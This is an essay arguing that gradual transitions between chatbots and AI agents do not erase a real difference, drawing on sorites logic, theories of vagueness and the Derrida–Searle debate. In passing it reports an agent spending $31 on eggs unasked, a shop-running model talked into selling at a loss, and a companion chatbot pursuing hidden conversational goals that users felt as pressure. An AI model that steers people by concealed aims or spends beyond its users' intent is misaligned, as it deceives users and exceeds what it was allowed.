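# The continuum fallacy in arguments that AI agents differ only in degree from chatbots

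## What does it mean to say that agents differ from chatbots only in degree?

The continuum fallacy is the mistake of inferring that two things do not really differ because nobody can draw a sharp line between them. Children differ from adults, for example, even though nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult. Many systems fall between chatbots and AI agents, which tempts people to make the same mistake and conclude that the distinction does not matter.

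A chatbot is a language model that answers messages, and its output has effects only through the person who reads it. If a traveller asks for a hotel in Lisbon, the chatbot names one, and the traveller still has to book the room. An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools and receiving the results. An agent would go to the booking site, find the hotel full, try another and pay for the room.

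The term "AI agent" is used in quite different ways. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) found no widely accepted definition and deliberately does not propose one. The OECD's February 2026 definition, quoted by Inria (2026), covers systems that perceive and act upon their environment "with a degree of autonomy". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes systems that pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight. Both descriptions use terms of degree, so neither gives a sharp boundary.

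### One model in two roles

A language model takes in text (newer ones also take in images) and produces text, whether it is used in an agent or a chatbot. The software around the model differs. In a plain chatbot, that software adds the user's message to the earlier conversation, passes it all to the model and shows the reply.

An agent needs a scaffold, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and repeated turns. The developer includes a list of tools and a format for requesting them in the model's input. When the model's output contains a request in that format, the scaffold runs the requested tool, such as a search or a program, and adds the result to the next input. The model then produces either another request or a final answer. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) describes the scaffold as usually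 simple software. It reports on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

Engineers have a shorter definition. At a developer conference in May 2025, Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic told a workshop that "agents are models using tools in a loop". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) welcomed the definition after a day of talks that had used the word without defining it. Four months later, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he adopted a version of it. His version adds that the loop runs to achieve a goal, which gives it a stopping point.

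The remark is accurate, but it makes an agent sound like very little, when the parts of the loop add a lot to what a model can do. In an example from Aalto University's *From Chatbots to Agents*, a chatbot without tools can only guess the current time, but the same model can check it if given a clock. The loop also provides some memory, because the model receives the record of its earlier steps at every turn. Longer jobs need more memory than that. Willison, in *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*, describes a research tool that Anthropic explained in June 2025, in which the lead model saved its plan outside the conversation because the conversation could hold only 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

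Permissions determine which actions have to wait for a person. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, frequently stopped to ask its users for confirmation. A developer could remove such stops without changing the model, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues more generally that autonomy is a design decision, separable from capability. Repeated turns add running time and expense. In Anthropic's data, compared with chats, agents used about four times as many tokens and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many.

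In 2023 a few open-source projects, including AutoGPT and BabyAGI, wrapped software around an existing language model and gave it a goal instead of a question. The resulting agents mostly got stuck, but Toner and colleagues saw them as a proof of concept that the gap between generating text and taking actions might be much smaller than researchers had assumed. This is probably the best evidence that agents differ from chatbots only in degree, since AutoGPT's makers did not have to invent a new sort of model. The evidence is limited, though, because developers have since trained models specifically for acting, including a new one that OpenAI built for Operator.

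### Eleven systems in a row

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop wants help with customers who pay late. The same model could be used in every system below, and each system differs from the next by a tool, a permission or some autonomy.

| No. | System | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain chat | Explains how to word a payment reminder |
| 1 | Web search | Looks up the rules on late fees before it answers |
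| 2 | Reading the user's files | Finds the overdue invoices in the owner's folders |
| 3 | Running code in isolation | Adds up the debts with a short program that cannot touch the rest of the computer |
| 4 | Drafting an email for a person to send | Writes a reminder, which the owner sends |
| 5 | Sending each email after approval | Sends one reminder each time the owner clicks "yes" |
| 6 | Sending batches after one approval | Sends forty reminders on a single "yes" |
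| 7 | Running commands, with approval only for risky ones | Updates the shop's records and pauses before deleting any |
| 8 | Working for hours unattended | Reconciles a year of accounts overnight |
| 9 | Starting work unprompted | Detects a missed payment and begins to chase it |
| 10 | Many copies that assign each other work and spend money | Divides bookkeeping, ordering and advertising among copies, which pay the suppliers |

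In a row of systems numbered 0 to 10, number 0 is clearly a chatbot, number 10 is clearly an agent, and no single step between them looks large. Philosophers call such a row a sorites series.

The two definitions separate chatbots from agents at different points in the series. Under Moran's, number 1 may already be an agent, since a web search is a tool and the model may call it several times. A reader of Willison's newsletter, simonw, made this objection to "tools in a loop", saying that it includes modern chatbots too, because a chatbot asked for restaurants in some city will run tools in a loop to find them. If the test is whether effects pass through a human reader, the change comes around numbers 4 and 5, where the system begins to send the mail instead of the owner. Even there, a person is still involved, because the owner has to say "yes".

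Real products match most of the systems in the row, though often only roughly. ChatGPT, as OpenAI launched it in late 2022, is number 0. In May 2025 the French company Mistral began selling developers a single package that covered numbers 1 to 3, with web search, a library for the user's documents and an isolated space for running code. Mistral called the results autonomous systems, while Willison described them as a set of instructions plus a bundle of tools in a loop. Google's Gmail has had a drafting feature like number 4 since 2023. Operator, with its constant requests for confirmation, corresponds to number 5, except that it booked tables and filled shopping baskets, whereas the shop's system sends mail.

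One case comes close to number 6. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) cites a *New York Times* story of April 2026 about an entrepreneur who used AI tools to set up a shopping site, generate advertisements and answer customers. He honoured the wrong prices that the software quoted, which suggests that nobody had checked each answer before it went out. Coding agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI belong at number 7 when their users let routine commands run automatically and require approval for dangerous ones. Willison listed these three in March 2026 as popular programs that both write and run code. Google's Jules, which left its test phase in August 2025, is a looser match for number 8. A programmer gives it a task and later gets back a proposed change to the code.

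The most everyday example of number 9 is a smart thermostat, which doesn't need a language model. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), an essay from a company that hosts AI models, counts smart thermostats as proactive agents because they adjust the heating without being asked. By that standard, a thermostat ranks above ChatGPT in initiative but far below it in nearly everything else, which suggests that the row may not be a single scale.

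Number 10 combines starting other agents with handling money, which developers first showed separately. In Anthropic's research tool, a lead agent started three to five others and gave each a part of the job, though early versions sometimes started fifty for a simple question. Hugging Face wrote in January 2025 that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that could buy things on their own. Within weeks, a *Washington Post* columnist reported that Operator had spent $31 on a dozen eggs. In June 2025, Anthropic described how its model Claude had run a small office shop, where, as Desai and Riedl recount, customers talked it into selling at a loss.

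These dates matter for reading older judgements of agents. At the CSET workshop in May 2024, participants asked an agent to reserve a library book at a particular branch, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Toner and colleagues concluded that agents were not yet particularly useful. In March 2026, Gardhouse and colleagues wrote that agents had become mainstream and that people widely used them to produce software, conduct business and automate personal tasks.

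### Degree and kind

Two things differ in degree when one has more of a property that both have. They differ in kind when one has a property or causal role that the other lacks. A laboratory thermometer differs in degree from a kitchen thermometer because it is more exact. A thermostat differs in kind from both because it switches the heating on, though it may well measure temperature less exactly than either. So a difference in kind doesn't have to be a large improvement in quality, and two things can differ in both ways at once.

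The language of degrees entered the discussion of AI agents early. In December 2023 a group at OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, proposed to speak of a system's "agenticness". By this they meant how far a system can reach complicated goals in complicated surroundings, adjusting as it goes and with little supervision, and they broke it into four components:

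- goal complexity, or how hard and how varied the goals are that the system can achieve;
- environmental complexity, for instance whether it can play any board game or only chess;
- adaptability to unexpected circumstances;
- independent execution, or how reliably it works without human intervention.

OpenAI's paper "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" sees "no clear line" between agents and GPT-4, the company's leading model at the time. In its account, even a system that only answers questions has some agenticness, and gains more when it can handle law as well as programming. The paper treats agenticness as separate from consciousness and from any drive of the system's own. Despite the lack of a clear line, most of the paper sets out practices for systems high on the scale, such as requiring approval for some actions, monitoring the system automatically and making sure that a person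 can interrupt it.

A year later, Toner and colleagues also declined to draw a dividing line and described a cluster of properties that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent. Their list, too, includes goal complexity and environment complexity. The third property is independent planning and adaptation, meaning whether the system works out its own route to the goal or follows steps specified in advance. The fourth is direct action, meaning that more agentic systems act on their environment themselves, while less agentic ones give a person information to act on.

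Direct action is the exception. In Toner and colleagues' hacking example, a chatbot that advises a hacker scores low because its effect on the world depends entirely on what the hacker chooses to put into practice. A system that plans and carries out the intrusion scores high, and one that wins a staged contest falls in between. The scores form a gradation, but the chatbot's low score reflects its causal role. A person either stands between the output and its effect or does not, and the chatbot could give far better advice while still depending on a person to act on it. Requiring approval for only some actions, as in number 7, blurs the contrast by mixing the two conditions within one system, but each action still either needs a person's approval or does not.

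*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) comes closest to a worked-out account of how degree and kind fit together. It names seven capacities, including representing the environment, having goals, planning, learning from feedback and doing all this without outside control. Each can come in degrees. Together they form what Chai and Railton call a "functional kind", and a system that has them can pursue a goal over time and through changing circumstances. A sponge larva has a little of this ability, while a grain of sand drifting in the same current has none, even if the two follow similar paths. If Chai and Railton are right, capacities that come in degrees can together make a difference in kind, so showing that every capacity is graded does not show that agents differ from chatbots only in degree.

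Lawyers have their own reasons for seeing a difference of kind. The law firm Baker McKenzie advised clients in 2026 that agents move AI "from content into conduct". Because an agent can enter computer systems and bind people to transactions, it falls under the law of contract, agency, tort and computer access as well as the content rules that govern chatbots.

### Three conclusions from one premise

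The claim that agents differ from chatbots only in degree can be modest. It can mean that the same model can play both roles and that systems of every intermediate kind exist, both of which are true. People have drawn, or partly drawn, three conclusions from this claim, and the conclusions differ so much that it can hardly support them all.

One conclusion people draw from this claim is that agents need no new caution. On this view, an agent is a familiar chatbot with more tools, so whatever sufficed for the chatbot will suffice again. The Cybersecurity Coalition came close to saying so in its 2026 comments to NIST, the US standards agency. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* summarises the comments as saying that agentic AI is an evolution, not a new paradigm, and that NIST should build on its existing standards.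 But the Coalition did not go on to conclude that agents need no new caution. It listed what agents change: they chain actions across several systems, and their risks depend heavily on their permissions and connections.

Others reach a similar conclusion, that existing laws and controls can largely handle agents, without the premise that agents differ from chatbots only in degree. The Center for Data Innovation argues in *Agentic commerce is coming* (2026) that fraud and unauthorised payments are old problems which existing law should largely cover. It cites Jodie Kelley, head of a payments trade association, who told a committee of Congress in January 2026 that many existing legal principles apply to agents. Even so, the Center wants regulators to update rules written for transactions that humans start. Desai and Riedl call agents "fundamentally software" and think that existing technical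 and legal controls can cope, provided that developers keep improving how well models follow human values. Their reason is an engineering one, that agents reach other companies' systems through APIs, which accept only certain requests and so limit what an agent can do. That argument would be just as strong or weak if agents differed from chatbots in kind.

Someone can oppose a separate framework for agents and still think that agents call for new caution. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* surveys more than eighty comments that NIST received in March 2026. The most common request was to extend existing frameworks rather than build a separate one. Yet the commenters generally treated agents as categorically different from chatbots, citing delegated authority, lasting memory and many-step action at machine speed. Anthropic told NIST that agents can cause a class of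 harm that existing security frameworks have no terms to describe.

The same premise can also be used to argue that if chatbots are agents to some degree, and agents are dangerous, then chatbots are already as dangerous as agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari provides the first step of this argument in a television interview quoted in Margaryan (2025), *AI is not an agent*, where he says, "AI is not a tool, it is an agent." Harari was talking about AI in general and added that it could take power away from people, but he did not compare the danger of a chatbot with that of an agent. Margaryan rejects his claim on the ground that agency requires forethought and intention, which is a more demanding sense of the word than engineers use.

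Some academics also defend the idea that chatbots already count as agents, though they do not claim that the two are equally dangerous. Shortly before Operator appeared, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Scientific American, for its article *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, that AI researchers had for decades viewed all systems as agents, some of them very simple. The philosopher AbuMusab argues in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents* that being able to hold a conversation is enough to make a chatbot a social agent, and that social agency comes in degrees.

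A related worry is sound, because a chatbot can evidently steer a conversation without any power to act outside it. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), which also treats a chatbot's agency as a matter of degree, studied 22 adults who talked for a month with "Day", a companion chatbot with conversational goals that they did not at first know about. Some felt pushed when Day persisted with a topic, and felt that it was taking over when it changed the subject. The study is small, though, and it measured how people experienced control, so it offers no way to compare a chatbot's influence with the harm that an agent could do by emptying a bank account.

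A third group concludes that "agent" is an empty label. Boris Mann wrote in May 2026, in a remark that Willison collected, that saying "11 AI agents" is meaningless, like saying "11 spreadsheets" or "11 browser tabs". His comparison shows that a count of agents reveals little about how much work they do, but not that the label is empty, since spreadsheets exist and differ from browser tabs.

Ori Goshen, co-head of the company AI21 Labs, avoids the word "agent" because it has become "very, very overloaded" (Dow Jones, *Understanding AI Agents*, 2025). He has a point about marketing, since Microsoft (2025) contrasts agents with chatbots and then presents its conversational assistant Copilot as "a kind of AI agent". But his complaint is that the word has several meanings, and each of them can still be clear. Willison's change of mind supports this. In August 2025 he still found the term "infuriatingly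 vague", having gathered 211 definitions that fell into about thirteen groups. By September he thought that engineers had converged on a definition, tools in a loop, and he began to use the word without apology, though the systems themselves were no more sharply divided than in August.

The critic Gary Marcus told Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, that agents would never deliver what their makers promised because they run on the same language models as chatbots. Newport's own example was OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu, but he made an exception for coding agents. Agents built on language models have since spread well beyond coding, into the business and personal tasks that Gardhouse and colleagues describe.

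## Why does "no sharp line" not show "no real difference"?

Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, usually gets the credit for the first version of the inference from "no sharp line" to "no real difference". One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. So two grains do not make a heap, nor do three, and by the same reasoning neither do a million. Philosophers call this argument the sorites, after *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. It is a paradox because the premises look true and every step looks valid, yet a million grains do make a heap.

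The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* gives three conditions that an argument must meet to count as a sorites:

- there is a way to order the cases along a dimension that decides whether the term applies, such as height for "tall";
- neighbouring cases differ only slightly, or not noticeably at all;
- the term is true of the first case and false of the last.

Neighbouring cases on the continuum differ so little that a vague term seems to apply to both or to neither. The philosopher Crispin Wright called this property of vague terms tolerance. The argument depends on the tolerance premise, which is the assumption that a term has this property.

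### Three forms of the argument

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop takes only light precautions with a plain chatbot, say a warning to the staff that its answers may be wrong and an occasional check. Would the same precautions be enough for the other ten systems in the row? Write L(k) for "light precautions are enough for system number k". The conditional form of the sorites goes through the row one system at a time:

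- L(0).
- If L(0), then L(1).
- If L(1), then L(2).
- And so on, up to: if L(9), then L(10).
- Therefore L(10).

The only rule it needs is modus ponens, which allows anyone who accepts "A" and "if A, then B" to conclude "B".

The inductive form replaces the ten conditionals with one general premise: for every system in the row, if L(k), then L(k+1). Together with L(0), this again gives L(10). Mathematicians use the same pattern to prove things about all whole numbers. People who say that an agent is only a chatbot with one more tool seem to rely on such a general premise, since they rarely go through the steps.

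The line-drawing form starts from two premises that most people would grant, that light precautions are enough for number 0 and that they are not enough for all eleven systems. There must then be a first system for which they are not enough, so for some k, L(k) is true and L(k+1) is false. This reasoning is as good as that of the inductive form, but its conclusion contradicts the tolerance premise. Together, the two forms seem to require anyone who uses the word "enough" both to draw a line somewhere in the row and to draw none.

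### The same premises in the other direction

The argument also works in reverse. Light precautions are not enough for number 10, where many copies divide up the work and pay the suppliers. They can hardly be enough for number 9, then, which is only slightly different, and so on down to number 0, the plain chatbot. The owner now has one argument that light precautions are enough for every system up to number 10, and another that they are not enough even for number 0.

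The reverse argument uses the same ten conditionals, because "if L(9), then L(10)" is logically equivalent to "if not L(10), then not L(9)". The two arguments differ only in where they start. It is also fairly safe to assume that precautions good enough for a riskier system are good enough for a less risky one. Together, this assumption and the ten conditionals imply that light precautions are enough either for all eleven systems or for none, but they give no reason to prefer one possibility over the other.

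One result is that number 10 needs no more caution than number 0, and the other is that number 0 needs as much as number 10. Both imply that the two systems need equal caution, but they disagree about how much. Someone who uses the tolerance premise to extend a chatbot's low level of caution up the row has no good reason to object when someone else uses it to extend an agent's high level down the row.

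Someone who wants to reassure people could reply that light precautions really are enough for number 10, so the argument's conclusion is true and there is no paradox. That might be right, but showing it would take evidence about such systems, for instance a long record of agents paying bills without trouble, and that evidence would make the row of small steps unnecessary.

It is also doubtful whether the row meets the first two conditions. A step may add a tool, a permission or some autonomy, which are not obviously amounts of one thing. And between number 4 and number 5, the system takes over sending the email from the owner. If that change calls for a new precaution, "if L(4), then L(5)" is false, and no theory of vagueness is needed to explain what went wrong. The theories matter for someone who finds every step too small to make a difference.

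### How philosophers reject the argument

Most philosophers who work on vagueness think the sorites contains a mistake, and most of them look for it in the tolerance premise. They disagree about what is wrong with that premise.

Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can find. On their view, one of the ten conditionals is false, but people cannot tell which. Williamson explains that such knowledge needs a margin for error. A person can know that a shade is blue only if slightly different shades are blue too, so nobody can know whether a shade right next to the boundary is blue. Epistemicism leaves ordinary logic untouched, but even its supporters grant that it is hard to believe. They say that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody could ever recognise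 the rule by which use does this.

Supervaluationists think there is no hidden boundary, because speakers have never settled on one. On their view, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If the acceptable cut-offs for "enough" fall at various points between number 3 and number 8, then L(0) is true and L(10) is false on all of them. The general premise is false, because every cut-off makes some conditional false. But no particular conditional is false, because none is false on every cut-off.

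Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, defends this theory partly because it distinguishes good principles from bad ones that look similar. "If someone is tall, anyone a hundredth of an inch shorter is tall" is false on every sharpening of "tall", but replacing "shorter" with "taller" makes it true on all of them. The theory also has the odd consequence that it is true that there is a last system for which light precautions are enough, but not true of any particular system that it is the last.

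Degree theorists say that truth comes in degrees, from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). On this view, L(k) becomes slightly less true with each system, and most or all of the conditionals are slightly less than completely true.

Diana Raffman's theory is less well known but fits the shop owner's problem closely. She argues that a vague word has many permissible stopping places and no boundary. In a row of people aged from 90 down to 50, one speaker may stop calling them old at 70 and another at 65, and neither is mistaken, but a speaker who calls all of them old is. Similarly, one owner might tighten the precautions at number 5 and another at number 7 without either being wrong, but an owner who reached number 10 without tightening them at all would have made a mistake.

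All these philosophers assume that the two ends of the row differ and ask how the argument could have obscured the difference. They have shown, in several independent ways, that a clear difference between the ends is consistent with the lack of any visible line in between. Because they start from that assumption, their agreement does not prove that agents need more caution than chatbots.

A few philosophers accept the paradox instead. Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler concluded in 1979 that there are no heaps and that nobody is bald or rich. They accept the argument only in the direction that denies such things, because accepting it in both directions would produce contradictions everywhere. Their view is about the best philosophical support for calling "agent" an empty label, but the same reasoning would make nearly every ordinary word empty, presumably including "chatbot", so it gives no reason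 to single out "agent".

### Ten conditionals, each true to degree 0.9

The degree theorists' answer can be worked out in numbers. Write |A| for the degree to which A is true. On a rule that Keefe takes from Kenton Machina, a conditional is completely true if its second part is at least as true as its first. If the second part is less true, the conditional loses exactly the difference:

|if A, then B| = 1 − |A| + |B|

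Suppose L(0) is completely true and each of the ten conditionals is true to degree 0.9. For the first conditional, 0.9 = 1 − 1 + |L(1)|, so |L(1)| is 0.9. For the second, 0.9 = 1 − 0.9 + |L(2)|, so |L(2)| is 0.8. Each conditional lowers the value by another 0.1, so |L(10)| is 0. If the conditionals are true to degree 0.9 or more, |L(10)| could therefore be as low as 0, and the argument doesn't guarantee that its conclusion is even slightly true, although every premise is at least nearly true.

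Something very similar happens with uncertainty. In a dialogue that opens Edgington's *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995), a student called John skips a lecture on the strength of a valid argument from two premises that are probably true. How probable does that make his conclusion? Call the uncertainty of a claim 1 minus its probability. Then the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot be greater than the uncertainties of its premises added together, a result that Edgington credits to Ernest Adams:

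u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ)

The proof has three steps. First, a claim that follows from a single premise is at least as probable as that premise, because the premise can't be true unless the claim is. Second, several premises can be joined by "and" into one. Third, the uncertainty of "A and B" is never more than the uncertainty of A plus that of B. Edgington shows this with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches, whose lengths of 0.9 and 0.8 stand for the probabilities of A and B. End to end the matches would measure 1.7, so to fit lengthwise in the box they must overlap by at least 0.7. The overlap is the probability that both claims are true, so the uncertainty of "A and B" is at most 0.3, the sum of the separate uncertainties, 0.1 and 0.2. Repeating this step extends the result to any number of premises.

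If each of John's two premises is at least 99 per cent probable, his conclusion is at least 98 per cent probable. But in a long argument, the conclusion can be very uncertain even if each premise is probable, because its uncertainty can be as great as the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Edgington's example is a lottery with a million tickets, but ten are enough to show this. If exactly one of ten tickets will win and all have the same chance, "ticket 1 won't win" has a probability of 0.9, as does the same claim about each other ticket. Together, the ten claims entail "no ticket will win", which has a probability of 0.

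The lottery shows the risk of approving an agent's permissions one at a time. An engineer may be 90 per cent sure at each of ten steps that the step needs no new precaution, but those judgements alone give no assurance that the ten steps together need none. If the engineer were 99 per cent sure about each step, they could be at least 90 per cent sure about all ten.

Edgington later applied the same mathematics to vagueness, replacing probabilities with what she calls verities, or degrees of closeness to clear truth. As Keefe explains, a conclusion's shortfall from clear truth cannot exceed the combined shortfalls of its premises, so a conclusion drawn from ten premises of verity 0.9 can have a verity of 0. The exact guarantee depends on what "if" means. On one natural reading, a conditional's verity is the verity its second part would have if people decided to count its first part as true.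 The verities then multiply, so ten conditionals of verity 0.9 guarantee the conclusion a verity of at least about 0.35. Edgington left open why verities should behave like probabilities. Decock and Douven (2017) defend the assumption by deriving verities from how concepts relate to each other.

Keefe is not persuaded that degrees explain the paradox. They work well for the long version, where each of the ten conditionals seems true because it is nearly true. But the inductive form has a single general premise, which seems just as convincing even though its verity in Edgington's theory is 0. Other degree theorists give a general claim the value of its least true instance, which in the shop would be 0.9. Then one nearly true premise, together with L(0), leads to a complete falsehood, so the number of premises does not explain the false conclusion. Keefe adds that people believe the general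 premise directly, without checking its instances, because a hundredth of an inch seems too little to matter.

This objection matters here because people tend to use the general premise when they argue about AI. The calculation shows that the long argument gives no guarantee, but it does not fully explain why the short one is so tempting. Raffman suggests that this is because any difference in how people treat two neighbouring cases is arbitrary, and they mistake arbitrary for wrong. It would be arbitrary for the shop's owner to start requiring a second signature at number 6 instead of number 7, but it might still be a good idea to start.

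### Small steps, missing lines and differences of degree

People who argue from the continuum often run together three inferences that fail for different reasons.

One mistaken inference is that small steps must add up to a small total. In examples from Edgington, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dieter doesn't care about the weight that one chocolate will add, and someone with an unwelcome task never minds whether it gets done today or tomorrow. The dieter gains weight and the task stays undone. The mistake has little to do with vague words. In Keefe's version of the sorites, the first man in a row is seven feet tall and each man is a hundredth of an inch shorter than the one before, so the four-thousandth is under four feet. These heights are exact, and anyone who expects the last man to be nearly as tall as the first has added wrongly. Small steps do sometimes make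 a small total, for instance if each is half the size of the one before, but finding out requires adding them up.

Another inference is that without a sharp line there is no distinction. This is about classification, so the sums are irrelevant to it. Everest is a counterexample, because its summit is on the mountain and the valley floor below is not, even though no millimetre on the way down marks the mountain's edge.

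The last inference is from a difference of degree to an unimportant difference. Edgington has a good counterexample, although she uses it for another purpose. A passenger is considering a flight that may arrive on time, arrive very late or crash. On one day, arriving on time is almost certain, and a crash is much less likely than a delay. On another day the order is the same, but arriving on time is only a little more likely than a delay, and a delay only a little more likely than a crash. The two flights differ only in degree, but the passenger should board only the first. A difference in kind can also be trivial. Giving a chatbot access to a clock lets it do something it could not do before, but hardly anyone would think this calls for a new law.

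Someone can reject one of these inferences and still make another. A person might agree that chatbots and agents are distinct, as children and adults are, but think the difference is too small to matter. A reply to that person should address the size of the difference and its consequences. Evidence about consequences would not directly settle the claim that "agent" is a meaningless word, because that claim is about classification.

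### Must a distinction be all or nothing?

The French philosopher Jacques Derrida offered a serious defence of the inference from a missing line to a missing distinction. It came out of his long quarrel with the American philosopher John Searle over speech act theory, which studies what people do by speaking, such as promising or giving orders. In *The Word Turned Upside Down* (1983), Searle reviewed Jonathan Culler's book about deconstruction, Derrida's way of reading texts for places where they undermine the oppositions they depend on. Searle complained that many literary theorists assume a distinction has to be rigorous and precise to be a distinction at all. He held that a distinction can have marginal cases and still be real, so a theory of fiction can be sound even if it doesn't divide fiction sharply from non-fiction. In his view, a precise theory of something indeterminate ought to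 describe it as indeterminate.

Searle thought, correctly, that Derrida made the same assumption as the literary theorists. When an interviewer put the passage to Derrida, he confirmed in *Limited Inc* (1988) that, in matters of theory and concepts, "unless a distinction can be made rigorous and precise it isn't really a distinction". He claimed that no philosopher or logician had ever given up this axiom.

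He argues that a concept either applies or does not, whatever people may find in experience. He says this holds even for the concept of a difference of degree, since two things either differ in degree or do not. He also argues that if theorists gave up this standard, they would have to add "a little" or "more or less" to every word, and Searle's own contrasts between literal and metaphorical speech, or serious speech and play-acting, would disappear.

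Derrida also asks how Searle can know which cases are marginal. In his book on speech acts, Searle wrote that he was "ignoring marginal, fringe, and partially defective promises" to study the clear ones. Derrida objects that Searle can't set aside a marginal promise unless he can already tell it from an utterance that is no promise at all, and asks how Searle could do that without a dividing line.

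"I promise to pay you on Friday" is clearly a promise, and "it will rain on Friday" is clearly not. "You should have the money by Friday" resembles both. It is a marginal case because speakers who know exactly what was said and meant may reasonably disagree about whether it is a promise. They can still see that it differs from the other two without settling that question. *Deconstruction and Speech Act Theory* reads Searle as treating "promise" as a concept with blurred edges and offering rules only for explicit promises.

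Derrida could point out that there is no sharp line between clear cases and marginal ones either. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and it is a problem for theorists who sort sentences neatly into true, false and indeterminate. But it doesn't support the argument that there is no distinction, because some cases are still clear even if we can't say exactly where the marginal ones begin.

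Derrida's claim about what philosophers accept is only partly true. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell did regard vagueness as a defect that an ideal language would remove. But Kit Fine had published a supervaluationist theory in 1975, and others had proposed logics for vague terms well before that. These theories rigorously describe concepts that have no sharp boundary. *Stephen Clark, the Laws of Logic and the Sorites* argues that gradual change doesn't force anyone to give up the basic laws of logic either. Derrida's remark about differences of degree can even support the other side, because whether one system can spend more money without approval than another is a yes-or-no question, though the amounts form a continuum.

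In a letter to the New York Review of Books, Louis Mackey of the University of Texas objected to Searle that problems do not go away when people relax their criteria, any more than adultery stops hurting when people loosen their idea of fidelity. Searle replied that he had never said they did. His own work suggests that he did not use blurred boundaries to excuse loose classification. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, he found that speech acts differ along several intersecting continua, and he took this as a reason to work out the separate ways in which a promise differs from a prediction.

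Derrida never concluded that blurred distinctions are unreal. He denied wanting to reduce the logic of all or nothing to nothing, and he rejected "indistinction" and vague approximation as firmly as Searle rejected false precision. Where a distinction does not work cleanly, he wanted theorists to analyse why and propose further distinctions. He also applied his demand only to concepts, not to "the colors of clouds or the taste of certain chewing gums". Anyone who cited him to show that chbots and agents do not really differ would be using his premise to support a conclusion he refused to draw.

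His objection to theories that leave out marginal cases was stronger. He argued that an account of promises has to explain how marginal promises are possible. An account of agents has to do the same, because many of the products people use fall between number 0 and number 10. A definition that covered only the two ends would be little help in describing a coding agent at number 7, which needs approval for only some of its actions.

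## When does gradualness rightly dissolve a distinction?

Some distinctions should be dropped once people notice that the cases shade into each other. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about which ones, because science has no sharp border with pseudoscience (such as astrology), with philosophy, or with the everyday reasoning of someone repairing a car. Boudry (2013), in *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, argues that the border with pseudoscience is still worth keeping, but that the other two hardly matter.

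### Loki's wager

In Norse myth, the trickster god Loki bet his head with some dwarfs and lost. When they came to collect, he agreed that the head was theirs but forbade them to touch his neck. In Boudry's version, everyone could see that some parts were head and others neck, but they never agreed about the parts in between, so Loki kept both. The vagueness may be a later addition, since in Hurstwic's *The Treasures of the Gods*, Loki just points out that the dwarf has no claim on his neck, and the gods agree. Boudry uses the name "Loki's wager" for the unreasonable insistence that a term can't be defined and therefore can't be discussed. The dwarfs in his version could have cut a little higher, through a part that everyone counted as head.

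Boudry argues against the philosopher Larry Laudan, who reviewed the criteria for science that philosophers had proposed since Aristotle in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983). Aristotle required certainty, which philosophers gave up in the nineteenth century when they accepted that any theory may turn out to be wrong. Karl Popper required that some possible observation could refute a theory, but flat-earthers and astrologers meet that requirement if they name an observation that would change their minds. Being well tested doesn't distinguish science either, because carpenters have good evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint, and some assumptions in cosmology have much less. Laudan concluded that no feature of evidence or method belongs to all the sciences and only to them. He called the problem of separating science from non-science a pseudo-problem and wanted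 to drop "pseudo-science" and "unscientific" as "hollow phrases".

Laudan's argument is only partly a continuum fallacy. He did demand necessary and sufficient conditions, and he thought a criterion too imprecise to settle the cases under investigation was no better than none. Derrida demanded something similar of concepts. Hansson (2025), in *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience*, rejects Laudan's demand, much as Searle rejected Derrida's. But Laudan's main argument is about the variety within science, not about gradual transitions between science and non-science. He accepted that people largely agree about the clear cases. He also kept the distinction between well-supported and poorly supported claims, which he thought was the one people need.

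Boudry replies that Laudan treated two problems as one. The normative problem is to separate theories that deserve belief from those that are only made to look as if they do. The territorial problem is to say where science stops and philosophy, history or everyday reasoning begins. Laudan objected that Popper's criterion counts flat-earthers as scientific, which is a normative complaint. He then objected that the criterion of good testing counts as science the claim that Bacon did not write Shakespeare's plays. That claim is well supported, so this second objection bears only on the territorial problem.

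Boudry grants that there is a twilight zone between science and pseudoscience, but he thinks clear examples on both sides are enough to distinguish them. But separating science from philosophy is, in most interesting cases, like separating the flour from the sugar in a piece of cake, which may be feasible but isn't very rewarding. So in his view, rejecting the normative border between science and pseudoscience repeats Loki's wager, while rejecting territorial borders, such as the one between science and philosophy, does not.

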